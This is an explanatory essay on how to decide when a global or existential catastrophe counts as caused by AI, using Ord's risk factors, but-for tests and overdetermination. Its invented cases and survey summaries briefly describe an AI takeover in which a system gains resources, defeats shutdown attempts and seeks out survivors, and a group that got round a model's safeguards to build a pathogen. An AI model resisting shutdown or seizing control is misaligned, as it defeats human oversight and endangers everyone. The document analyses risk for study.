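# When a catastrophe counts as caused by AI: direct risks, risk factors and shared causes

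## The question and three cases to test it on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe without being its only cause. If AI advice helped start a nuclear war, rival governments, their arsenals and a crisis would also be among the causes. If AI helped terrorists start a pandemic, the terrorists would still have chosen to start it. When AI is one of several causes of a catastrophe, does it count as an AI catastrophe? Anyone who estimates "the risk from AI" has to answer this question in some way to decide which events to include.

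The answer can change risk estimates considerably. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely it is that more than 10% of the people alive die within some five-year period before 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave 15% for such an event from any cause and 10% for one related to AI. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI under that assumption, and roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a low share rejected that premise and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but report different risks from AI.

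### Existential and global catastrophe

Most published forecasts define a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Today that would be more than 800 million deaths. Metaculus, a forecasting website, puts the toll at at least 40 times that of COVID-19. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but people can check forecasts against it by counting deaths.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. This definition is based on those of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. The survivors of an all-out nuclear war might live on at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world.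 Humanity would survive in both cases, but the loss could be about as bad as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost all real influence over civilisation's future.

An event can meet one definition without meeting the other. A pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity is a global catastrophe, but it is not existential if the survivors rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship that seizes power with little bloodshed is an existential catastrophe but not a global one. An argument that AI could kill a billion people therefore does not establish that it could end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone making the second claim must also explain why survival, adaptation and recovery would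 all fail.

Permanence is hard to judge, because nobody living through a disaster can be certain that it will last. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. She still counts its arrival as an existential catastrophe, because it moves nearly all the probability from good futures to terrible ones. On that view, people can judge an event by the prospects it leaves, before they know how things will turn out.

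Greaves also finds a causal puzzle in defining an existential catastrophe as any event that "brings about" the loss of most of the future's value. Suppose someone helps a stranger across a road, and the small delay changes which people are later born, which leads a century later to a permanent dictatorship. Read literally, the definition makes helping the stranger an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange", and one remedy she considers is to require that the causal chain be predictable, or robust to small changes in how things began. Any account of AI-caused catastrophe faces the same problem. If every contribution counted, almost any disaster after AI came into wide use would qualify as caused by AI.

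### Conditional probability

Forecasts about AI often take a conditional form: the probability of one thing, on the supposition that another is true. For events A and B,

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose that AI progresses rapidly in 200 of 1,000 equally likely futures, and that a global catastrophe occurs in 30 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. The probability of catastrophe is then 15% given rapid progress, 5% without it, and 7% overall. The probability of rapid progress given catastrophe is about 43%, because 30 of the 70 futures with a catastrophe had rapid progress.

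Forecasters have asked questions in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe given a certain speed of AI progress. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". Neither condition settles what "due to" means. The arithmetic in the example would be the same even if some of the 30 catastrophes were asteroid strikes, or wars that AI did nothing to provoke.

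### A war, a pandemic and a failure of institutions

The difficulty is easier to see in specific cases. The three below are invented, but each draws on a mechanism that researchers have described.

In the war case, two hostile nuclear powers are in a standoff at sea after a collision has killed sailors on both sides. Both militaries use AI systems to interpret satellite and radio data and to rank options for commanders, and both let software respond to cyberattacks without human approval. One state moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. The second state's AI system rates the move as probably preparation for a first strike and recommends striking first. By then the two sides' cyber programs have been exchanging attacks for several minutes, and part of an early-warning network has gone offline. The second state's president, who has less than ten minutes to decide,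 accepts the recommendation and orders a launch. The first state's government then orders a launch in return. More than a billion people die, most of them in the famine that follows. People give both orders, and no AI system controls a nuclear weapon.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe a closely related danger in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. If AI lets one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and that fear pushes even defensive leaders to escalate early in a crisis. They argue that AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting involved no AI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that accidents in automated warfare could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the captain and the political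 officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. The president's staff in the war case have very little time for such a conversation.

In the pandemic case, a dozen people want to kill as many others as they can. They have money, a laboratory and two members with some training in biology. With only ordinary books, websites and software, they would have had about a 10% chance of making and releasing a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. A general-purpose AI model helps them plan the work and find their mistakes, which raises the chance to 40%, and they succeed. The disease spreads faster than health services can respond and kills more than a tenth of humanity in two years. The model did what its users asked. Its developer had tried to block such requests, but the group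 found a way around the block.

Groups with such aims have existed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, which fell far short of the cult's aim. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the worry that language models might advise groups that would otherwise have been incapable of developing biological weapons.

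The institutions case unfolds over fifteen years. Cheap synthetic media and automated fraud lead people to distrust official messages, including true ones. Ministries hand forecasting, procurement and emergency planning to AI systems, and the officials who could have checked the results retire and are not replaced. Some of the systems work well. No single decision looks disastrous, and nobody intends the overall result. Then a huge volcanic eruption cuts harvests across much of the world for two years. Governments a generation earlier would have shared out stocks, kept trade open and kept nearly everyone alive. The governments now in power cannot agree on how much food there is. Citizens ignore the rationing rules, exporters close their borders, and several large states break down. More than a tenth of humanity dies in the famine.

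Much of the mechanism comes from Bales, who uses "polycrisis" to mean that several harms from AI interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone. Some of these harms are systemic, meaning that they emerge from the actions of many agents and from diffuse changes rather than from a single acute event. Sienicki and Sienicki add that when people distrust emergency messages, societies respond worse to pandemics, military crises and economic shocks that AI may not have caused. AI is then a risk factor, meaning that it raises the total probability of catastrophe by making other dangers more likely or harder to survive.

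All three events are global catastrophes by the 10% definition. Whether any of them is existential depends on what the survivors manage to rebuild.

In an AI takeover, by contrast, a highly capable AI system pursues goals that its developers never intended. It gains money, computing power and control of infrastructure, defeats attempts to shut it down, and then kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Bales calls this the power-seeking threat model and notes that researchers have explored it relatively well. Almost everyone would call the result an AI catastrophe, even though people built the system, gave it access and failed to stop it. The label still fits despite these human mistakes because the system's own actions do the harm, against the wishes of everyone involved. Defining AI risk as takeover alone would exclude the war, the pandemic and the famine. Sienicki and Sienicki instead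 treat autonomous action by AI as one category of AI-related harm, alongside human misuse and organisational failures.

### What the answer is for

*Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the notion of cause a "multi-purpose tool". People use it to predict what will happen if certain conditions come together, to explain what has already happened, and to decide how far someone is responsible. Prediction requires the whole set of conditions that would produce the outcome, while explaining and assigning responsibility each involve picking out particular conditions from that set, on different grounds. Three practical purposes matter most for catastrophes and AI.

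One purpose is to estimate and compare risks. A government dividing its money between AI safety, arms control and public health would like to know how much danger each one addresses. It needs probabilities and a consistent rule for events that belong under more than one heading, since separate estimates can cover the same catastrophe.

Another purpose is to choose what to prevent, and for that the most useful cause to name is one that somebody can change. According to *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), the philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the "handle" criterion. The paper also repeats an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a man with stomach ulcers gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcers. Both may be right, but they point to different remedies.

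Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better vision software would not have removed that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may help more than asking what set the snow moving.

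The third purpose is to assign responsibility. According to the encyclopedia, modern law holds only people and bodies with legal personality, such as companies and states, responsible for harm. Even if AI caused the harm, a court must therefore still decide whether the developer, the operator, the user or some combination of them is responsible. Causing harm is also neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. An employer can be liable for what an employee did, and a person who causes harm without breaking any legal duty may not be liable.

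People with these three purposes can agree on every fact about what happened and still reasonably name different causes. A forecaster might count the deaths in the pandemic case as part of AI risk because the model made them more likely. A health agency with no power over AI models might do the most good by working on faster vaccines. A prosecutor would start with the dozen people who released the pathogen.

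In practice the purposes are hard to keep apart. The philosopher W. H. Dray called Hart and Honoré's distinction between causal inquiries that explain and those that attribute responsibility "remarkably elusive". Alicke's experiments give some reason to share his doubt. In one, 174 students read about John, who was speeding home when he hit another car. Half read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine. His speed and the collision were the same in both versions. When asked for the primary cause of the accident, 43 of the 87 students who read about the present named John's conduct, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. Answers to a survey question about whether AI "caused" a disaster may likewise reflect both how much respondents blame AI companies and what they believe about the probabilities.

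## Direct risks and risk factors

Researchers who study existential risk usually handle contributing causes with Toby Ord's distinction between direct risks and risk factors, from *The Precipice* (2020). A direct risk could itself destroy humanity's long-term potential, as an AI takeover could. A risk factor, such as a loss of public trust in institutions, contributes mainly through its effect on other dangers. Many dangers, including AI, are both direct risks and risk factors.

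### Ord's definitions and measure

The distinction between direct risks and risk factors is modelled on epidemiology. Lung cancer is a cause of death. Smoking is a risk factor rather than a disease, and it makes lung cancer much more likely, and heart disease as well. Epidemiologists can sort a year's deaths by disease, counting each death once. They can also estimate how many of those deaths would not have happened if nobody had smoked. That estimate includes deaths from several diseases. It also overlaps with the estimates for high blood pressure and obesity, because a smoker with high blood pressure who died of a heart attack might have survived if either risk factor had been absent.

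Ord's examples of risk factors include global economic stagnation and a breakdown of the international order. The threat of such things may also qualify, since fear of them can cause discord. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, following Ord, defines the opposite, an existential security factor, as something that decreases the probability of an existential catastrophe. His examples include strong institutions for avoiding existential risk and peace between great powers. He also allows that a variable can raise risk at some levels and lower it at others. Economic growth may be one such variable, since a richer world can afford better defences but may also invent dangerous technologies sooner.

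To measure a factor, Ord compares the total existential risk at different levels of it. The simplest comparison is between the world as it is and the same world without the factor:

contribution of F = P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe if F were removed).

His main example is war between great powers, on the scale of the two world wars. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagines pressing a button that guarantees no such war for a century. He thinks this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war contributes about one in sixty, far more than asteroids and volcanoes together. Besides deaths in battle, the estimate includes how the expectation of war affects arms programmes and diplomacy, even in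 decades when nobody fights.

This measure is useful because it puts risk factors and direct risks on one scale. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people worried about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who works on relations between China and America, although the second person may be addressing much more of the risk. The contributions of different factors may not add up to the total risk, because removing one factor changes how much removing the next would reduce the risk.

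Ord also called the idea dangerous, because almost anything people already care about, such as better education, could count as a security factor, and they might use the concept to justify whatever work they already preferred. AI raises a similar problem. A technology that affects most of the economy will affect most dangers in some way, so a government learns very little from hearing only that AI is a risk factor. It also needs to know how large the effect is and how it comes about. Ord is sceptical of stories in which two rare disasters coincide, because two independent events that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance have only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening together. He finds it more plausible that a factor such as climate change does its harm by putting steady strain on governments, which might raise the largest existing risks by about a tenth.

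Such an effect is much harder to estimate than the effect of smoking. Epidemiologists can compare millions of smokers with millions of people who never smoked, but we have only one world, so we can't compare how often extinction happens with and without great-power war. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, raises this problem and finds no method in the chapter for solving it. Ord's estimate of a tenth is therefore an informed guess.

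### A model of great-power war

Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), tried to break that guess into parts in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. He considered the United States, China, India and Russia, after reading several book-length reviews and speaking to about 20 experts. He put the chance of a serious direct war between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of one deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%.

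Clare describes several routes from great-power rivalry to existential catastrophe. Tension can do damage without fighting, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear arsenals after 1945. A war could directly kill everyone or wreck civilisation beyond recovery. Humanity could also survive the war but then succumb to a second disaster or fall under the permanent rule of a totalitarian victor.

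In his model, most of the risk comes from a sequence of events involving weapons that do not exist yet. He estimates each step in that sequence twice, once for a century without a great-power war and once for a century with one.

| Step | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| States develop radically more destructive weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Somebody uses them, on purpose or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
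| Their use leads to existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Values from inside these ranges show how to measure a risk factor with the model. Suppose the chance of new weapons is 70% with or without a war. If a war happens, the chance that they are used is 50% and the chance that their use is catastrophic is 10%, which gives a total risk of 3.5%. Without a war, those two chances fall to 15% and 5%, and the total risk is about 0.5%. War therefore adds about three percentage points of risk in a century when it happens. If the chance of war is 35%, pressing Ord's button would remove about one percentage point of risk.

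Clare's total is between 1% and 2% by 2100, and more than 99% of it comes from future weapons. Each of the other routes includes at least one very unlikely step. For example, he estimates that a war would have a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a permanent totalitarian victory, based on a 1% chance that a global totalitarian regime follows the war and a 1% chance that its rule is unbreakable.

Clare notes that his total "lines up nicely" with Ord's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates cover different things. Ord expected peace to help by improving cooperation and reducing weapons-building. Clare left out the effects of tension without war because he was too unsure of them. Tension might help in some ways, for example by prompting states to develop defences. Several academics who saw the model "kind of hated it", and pointed out that it lacked feedback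 between new weapons and tension. Clare expects some of his probabilities to change tenfold with further research.

He could not estimate the share of great-power risk that comes from AI development, which is the most important part of the model for AI and which he calls "a key question". 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* also suggests that competition over advanced AI may increase the danger of war. If the decisive future weapon relied on AI, the same percentage point of risk could appear in estimates of both war risk and AI risk.

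### Whether the distinction holds up

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an online discussion, opens with the suspicion that there is little difference between the two. Part of the argument is mathematical. If a factor is anything that raises the probability of a catastrophe, the relation runs both ways. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(X given Y) > P(X) exactly when P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y).

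Swapping X and Y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so P(Y given X) > P(Y) must also hold. For example, a great-power war might occur in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures, an engineered pandemic in 50, and both in 10. A war then raises the probability of a pandemic from 5% to 10%, and a pandemic raises the probability of a war from 10% to 20%. Each doubles the probability of the other, so we can't tell from these probabilities which is the risk factor and which is the risk.

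One reply in the same discussion is that this difficulty applies to causation in general. Newton's equation relating force, mass and acceleration doesn't specify a direction of causation either, yet pushing a sofa causes it to move. The reply draws on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who analyses causes by asking what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing. He writes the probability of X when someone makes Y happen as P(X given do(Y)), to distinguish it from the probability of X when someone learns that Y has happened.

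In the example, suppose that armies at war sometimes release pathogens, and that pandemics have no effect on war. Of the 900 futures without a war, 40 (about 4.4%) have a pandemic. A treaty that prevented every war would bring all 1,000 futures to that rate, reducing the number of pandemics from 50 to about 44. A perfect vaccine would prevent all the pandemics but none of the 100 wars. If a collapse of diplomacy were instead producing both, the frequencies could be the same, but preventing the wars alone might leave every pandemic in place.

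Ord's measure has this form, since pressing a button is an intervention. Ord applies the same idea to climate change in a later review of how the risks have changed. People lowered the danger by emitting less than they would have under business as usual. Scientists also found evidence that temperatures will respond less strongly to emissions than they had feared, which changed the estimate without making the world safer. The symmetry argument therefore refutes a definition of "factor" based on correlation alone, but not Ord's measure.

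However, interventions do not show that some dangers are direct risks and others factors by nature. Climate change might make the Earth unable to support complex societies, or it might leave them more exposed to other dangers. A pandemic could end civilisation or weaken it before something else ends it. The reply is to accept this and treat "factor" as relative to the problem someone is working on. People call a danger a factor when it matters to them mainly through its effect on something else. Great-power conflict is an outside factor for a specialist in biological weapons, as bioterrorism is for a diplomat trying to prevent nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

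Suppose a pandemic kills much of humanity, and then a war causes the permanent collapse of what is left. If the direct risk is whichever event came last, it is the war, even though most people think of pandemics as direct risks and wars as risk factors. But if the survivors would have recovered from either disaster alone, preventing either one would have saved civilisation, regardless of their order. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give a real example with the same structure. In the deadliest crash in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. The collision would not have happened without an earlier terrorist attack at another airport, which diverted traffic to Tenerife and caused so much congestion that planes had to taxi along the runway they would normally have kept clear.

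The distinction between direct risks and risk factors works best as a description of pathways to catastrophe. Great-power war has a direct path if the fighting itself destroys civilisation, and an indirect path if mistrust prevents states from containing a pandemic. Ord's measure can cover both paths together. Sorting whole dangers into two lists adds nothing to that measure, and makes it easy to forget that a listed factor might kill people directly. Calling a path indirect still helps people decide what to do, because another danger has to occur first and they may be able to stop it separately. If AI makes governments quicker to threaten war, diplomats can still prevent the war, but they would have no comparable opportunity against an AI system that was already killing people.

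### How a catastrophe starts, spreads and finishes

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each extinction risk three times instead of once. Humanity has three layers of defence. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response keeps it from reaching global scale, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability that a given danger causes extinction is therefore a product,

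p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe at all, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If c is 20%, g is 25% and e is 2%, then p is 0.1%. Doubling any one of the three doubles p. An AI system that made pandemics twice as hard to contain would add as much to the extinction risk from pandemics as one that made outbreaks twice as common.

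Each stage has its own classes of risk. A catastrophe can start naturally or with people. Small groups may fail to foresee the harm (an unseen risk), foresee it without intending it (an accident) or intend it (a malicious risk). Large populations may not know of the harm, know of it but fail to coordinate, or be in open conflict. The damage can be large from the outset, grow through a single powerful step, which the paper calls leverage, or cascade through many smaller ones. In the final stage, the catastrophe may reach every place where people could live, travel with them as a disease does, or come from an agent that seeks out survivors. It may also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the habitat or destroying a capability that long-term survival depends on.

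The table below shows how the scheme applies to the three invented cases and AI takeover. The last column covers the scenario in which the damage continues to extinction.

| Case | How it starts | How it spreads | How it could finish everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Accident: an AI system misjudges a defensive move | Leverage: two launch orders, given in haste | Habitat: cold and darkness end farming |
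| Pandemic | Malicious: AI helps a group that wants to kill | Cascade: infection | Carried by people wherever they live |
| Eruption and famine | Natural: a volcano | Large at once, and governments that AI has weakened cannot share food | Capability: states collapse and never recover |
| AI takeover | Unseen harm | Leverage: a sudden jump in ability | Agency: AI seeks out the survivors |

Classifying the famine by origin alone would make it a natural disaster and leave out AI. Using three stages includes AI at the stage where it does its damage, the failure to respond. The row for takeover follows the paper's example of an AI agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues labelled this risk "unseen" in 2020 because they knew of no learning algorithm that could behave that way. That label is now out of date, because researchers have since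 studied the danger extensively, and a developer who went ahead despite their warnings would be causing something closer to a foreseen accident.

AI can also affect the later stages of disasters it did not start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect automation to create larger systems with no humans involved, and so more opportunities for damage to cascade. They note that responses fail more easily when trust is low, the threat is hard to recognise, or events move too fast. AI could worsen any of these conditions. Survivors are least resilient against an intelligent opponent, which could anticipate their plans. For example, an AI system could search for a submarine crew that might have escaped a virus because nobody aboard carried it.

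Risk factors are conditions that weaken the defences against many dangers at once, whether or not they could cause extinction themselves. A regional war, or a global catastrophe that humanity survives, may do this by damaging cooperation between governments. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction, but argues that a civilisation that avoids them will be much better placed to deal with whatever could cause it. On that view, nuclear war and pandemics matter for human survival in large part because they would weaken humanity's defences.

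The three-stage scheme covers only extinction, so it leaves out a permanent dictatorship that keeps everyone alive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not consider how the defence layers or the different risks interact, although AI could plausibly weaken several layers at once. They also admit that there is no clear line between destroying a vital capability, which counts as an extinction risk, and merely damaging it, so the boundary between risk and risk factor is still blurred at the last stage.

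### AI in several roles at once

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, draw a diagram that links the effects of AI to risk factors, and the risk factors to sources of existential risk such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and unaligned AI. They aim to show that such paths exist for AI systems already in use or likely soon, without assuming that AI will ever match human intelligence in general.

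One of their examples is rivalry between states over AI. If governments believe they are in a race, they may cooperate less on other problems, spend more on autonomous weapons and take fewer safety precautions with AI itself. This rivalry could therefore increase several dangers. It also connects AI to its own direct risk, because competition today could make a future system more likely to escape control. A list that gives each danger a single cause leaves out that connection.

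Unlike Clare's model, their diagram has no probabilities on its arrows. It can therefore include effects that nobody knows how to quantify, but it doesn't show which effects matter. If the paths strengthen one another, as in Bales's polycrisis model, estimating each arrow separately would understate their joint effect.

AI could also reduce existential risk, which would make it a security factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI could help people devise, coordinate and carry out responses to existential dangers, though they largely set the benefits aside and do not estimate the net effect. AI might strengthen any of the three defence layers. For example, it could help officers recognise a false alarm before anyone launches a missile, speed up the design of a vaccine, or help survivors work out how to grow food under a darkened sky.

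AI can be a direct risk, a risk factor and a security factor at once because the word covers many systems and many uses. One system might seize power while another helps to contain an epidemic. A single model can also both raise and lower risk, since knowledge that helps a laboratory make a vaccine may help a terrorist make a pathogen. The software in the war case gave bad advice in a crisis, but the same software might have caught a faulty radar reading the year before. If we ask only whether AI as a whole raises or lowers risk, we can miss large effects in both directions because the net effect may be small.

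The timing of advanced AI can also involve a tradeoff between its role as a danger and its role in reducing other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) divides risks into state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up while humanity remains vulnerable, as the risk from asteroids does while nobody can deflect a large one. A step risk comes from a particular transition, such as the invention of a dangerous technology. If advanced AI could end some state risks, getting it ten years sooner would reduce humanity's exposure to them by ten years, but it would also leave ten years less to prepare for the most dangerous step in AI's own development.

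## Would the catastrophe have happened without AI?

Ord measures a risk factor by imagining the world without it. The same idea applies to a single past event: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern calls this "but-for" test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. He traces the idea at least to David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause partly by the condition that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

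The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. To decide what would have happened without A, he considered the possible worlds without A that are most similar to ours. If B does not occur in those worlds either, B depends on A. Lewis counted A as a cause of B if a chain of such dependences leads from A to B. In the war case, we would imagine a world that matches ours until the AI system makes its recommendation, but where the system recommends waiting. If the president would then have waited, the recommendation was a but-for cause of the war. The president's order was also a but-for cause, so naming AI as a cause does not excuse anyone else.

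### A but-for definition of AI catastrophe

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) used a but-for definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which covers any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, even if AI did not do the killing. In August 2020 they sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that such a catastrophe had occurred and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the one that happened.

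Three of the forms involve AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, many systems accidentally learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically. In the third, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The remaining named forms are misuse and war. In the war scenario, deliberate human actions are the proximate cause, but the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI. The invented war case fits that description if it permanently wrecks civilisation.

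The median probability for each of the five forms was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three forms involving AI systems with the wrong goals. So these researchers thought that much of the existential risk from AI, under a but-for definition, lay outside the scenarios people usually call AI takeover.

The survey is weak evidence about the exact proportions. Every scenario got a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios overlap. The answers date from 2020. They all assume that a catastrophe due to AI has occurred, so they don't indicate how likely one is.

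### Without which AI?

Applying the test requires deciding what would have existed in place of the AI. Reasonable choices lead to different verdicts on the war case.

| Comparison world | What would probably have happened | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Human analysts judge the launcher movements, and cyberattacks unfold more slowly | AI probably was |
| The developer of the military's model never releases it | The military buys a rival's model, which gives the same advice | This release was not |
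| The same AI under better rules | Officers must approve each cyber response, so the warning network stays online and the president has more time | The lack of such rules probably was |

These verdicts are compatible because each concerns a different cause. A historian might care about AI as a whole, while a court hearing a claim against the developer would care about one release. The sentence "AI caused the war" could refer to either.

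A world with no AI is also the hardest of these to imagine. It would differ from ours for many years before the crisis, with different weapons, military budgets and perhaps leaders, so the ships might never have collided. Lewis's method gives clearer answers when the change is small and comes late, such as one model giving different advice on one day.

Under Clarke and colleagues' definition, a catastrophe counts as due to AI if any different handling of AI could have prevented it. Suppose AI warning systems catch two false alarms that would each have started a nuclear war, and later start one war themselves. Without AI, there would have been two wars instead of one. The war that did happen still counts as due to AI, since better rules for the same systems would have prevented it. The number of catastrophes due to AI under this definition therefore does not measure whether AI made the world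 more dangerous.

Researchers who estimate AI risk in advance have to make the same choice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without large language models and then the amount they add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline, since there would be no AI system to lose control of. For many other risks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whose. In the pandemic case, the group had a 10% chance of success with books, websites and ordinary software, and the model raised it to 40%, an increase of 30 percentage points. If a rival's model would already have given the group a 35% chance, the increase is only 5 points.

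The pandemic case may also have no simple yes or no answer, because the group had some chance of succeeding without AI. Halpern suggests assigning probabilities to the competing accounts of how the world works and what happened, so that we can speak of the probability that one event caused another. The attributable fraction is one way to estimate such a probability from the two risks.

### Disasters that AI could have prevented

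Failing to do something can also be a but-for cause. A commenter on Clarke and colleagues' survey imagined that nobody has built human-level AI by 2050, and that a nuclear war in that year causes an existential catastrophe. An AI with the right goals would have prevented the war. The commenter pointed out that, under the survey's wording, this technically seems to be a catastrophe due to AI. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents may not have read the question that way, and one respondent remembered being unsure.

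This reading makes the category very broad. An asteroid strike would count as an AI catastrophe if a well-designed AI would have deflected the asteroid. So would a natural pandemic, if AI could have produced a vaccine in time. Clarke and colleagues require the fault to lie in human decisions, so a disaster does not qualify if the AI needed to prevent it is physically impossible. But the more capable AI could have been, the more disasters qualify, even if nobody ever built any AI.

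Another commenter objected that the definition combines the risks of too much AI with the risks of too little. The remedy might be to stop research if most of the risk came from reckless development, or to fund more if it came from delay. Clarke and colleagues answered that in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that they were asking what had gone wrong rather than what to do. Their answer is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much of the future depends on decisions about AI, but a single number that covers both dangers is nearly useless to a government choosing a policy.

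People rely on expectations when they decide whether an omission caused something. If a neighbour promised to water your plants and forgot, people say that the neighbour's failure killed them. Nobody blames a stranger in the next town, although the plants would also have lived if the stranger had watered them. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock formalised this idea by ranking possible situations according to how normal they are. In their version, something counts as a cause of an outcome only by comparison with a situation at least as normal as the one that occurred.

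On this approach, AI is among the causes of the war if the military had a tested AI system for recognising false alarms and broke its own procedures by leaving it switched off. Failing to invent a superhuman AI peacekeeper would not count as a cause. The drawback is that causal claims depend on standards about what people should have done. Two forecasters who agree about what happened could still disagree about what caused the war, because they disagree about how much AI development is normal.

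### When two models would each have been enough

The but-for test has a different problem when several causes could each have produced the outcome alone. Suppose the group in the pandemic case would certainly have failed without help from an AI model, and two developers have released suitable ones, Model A and Model B. The group puts its questions to both, and either set of answers would have been enough. Neither model passes the test, because the pandemic would still have happened if only that model had been missing. Yet if neither model had been available, the pandemic would not have happened. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, when either alone would have been enough.

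Suppose instead that the group uses only Model A, but would have switched to Model B if Model A had refused to help. This is called pre-emption, where one cause produces the effect before a backup can. The release of Model A again fails the but-for test. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. The bottle would have broken even without her throw, yet almost everyone says that she broke it.

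Lewis's chains of dependence solve some cases of pre-emption. Once the group has Model A's instructions and has stopped looking for others, the pandemic depends on those instructions, and the group would not have had them without Model A. But the chain breaks if the backup is still on its way when the outcome occurs, as Billy's rock was. Chains of dependence do not help with overdetermination either.

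The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a repair, the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts a condition as a cause if the condition belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. When the group uses both models, the conditions include its aim, its laboratory and the answers from each model. Without Model B's answers, the remaining conditions are still enough to cause a pandemic, but they would not be enough if Model A's answers were also missing. Model A's answers are therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are Model B's.

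If the group uses only Model A, Model A's answers pass the test in the same way. Model B's answers cannot belong to any set of actual conditions, because the group never received them. But someone might argue that Model B's availability and the group's determination to try every model it could find were already sufficient for a pandemic. Halpern complains that definitions in ordinary English leave open what counts as a sufficient condition. He and Judea Pearl, whose work on interventions supports Ord's measure, wrote a definition in equations instead.

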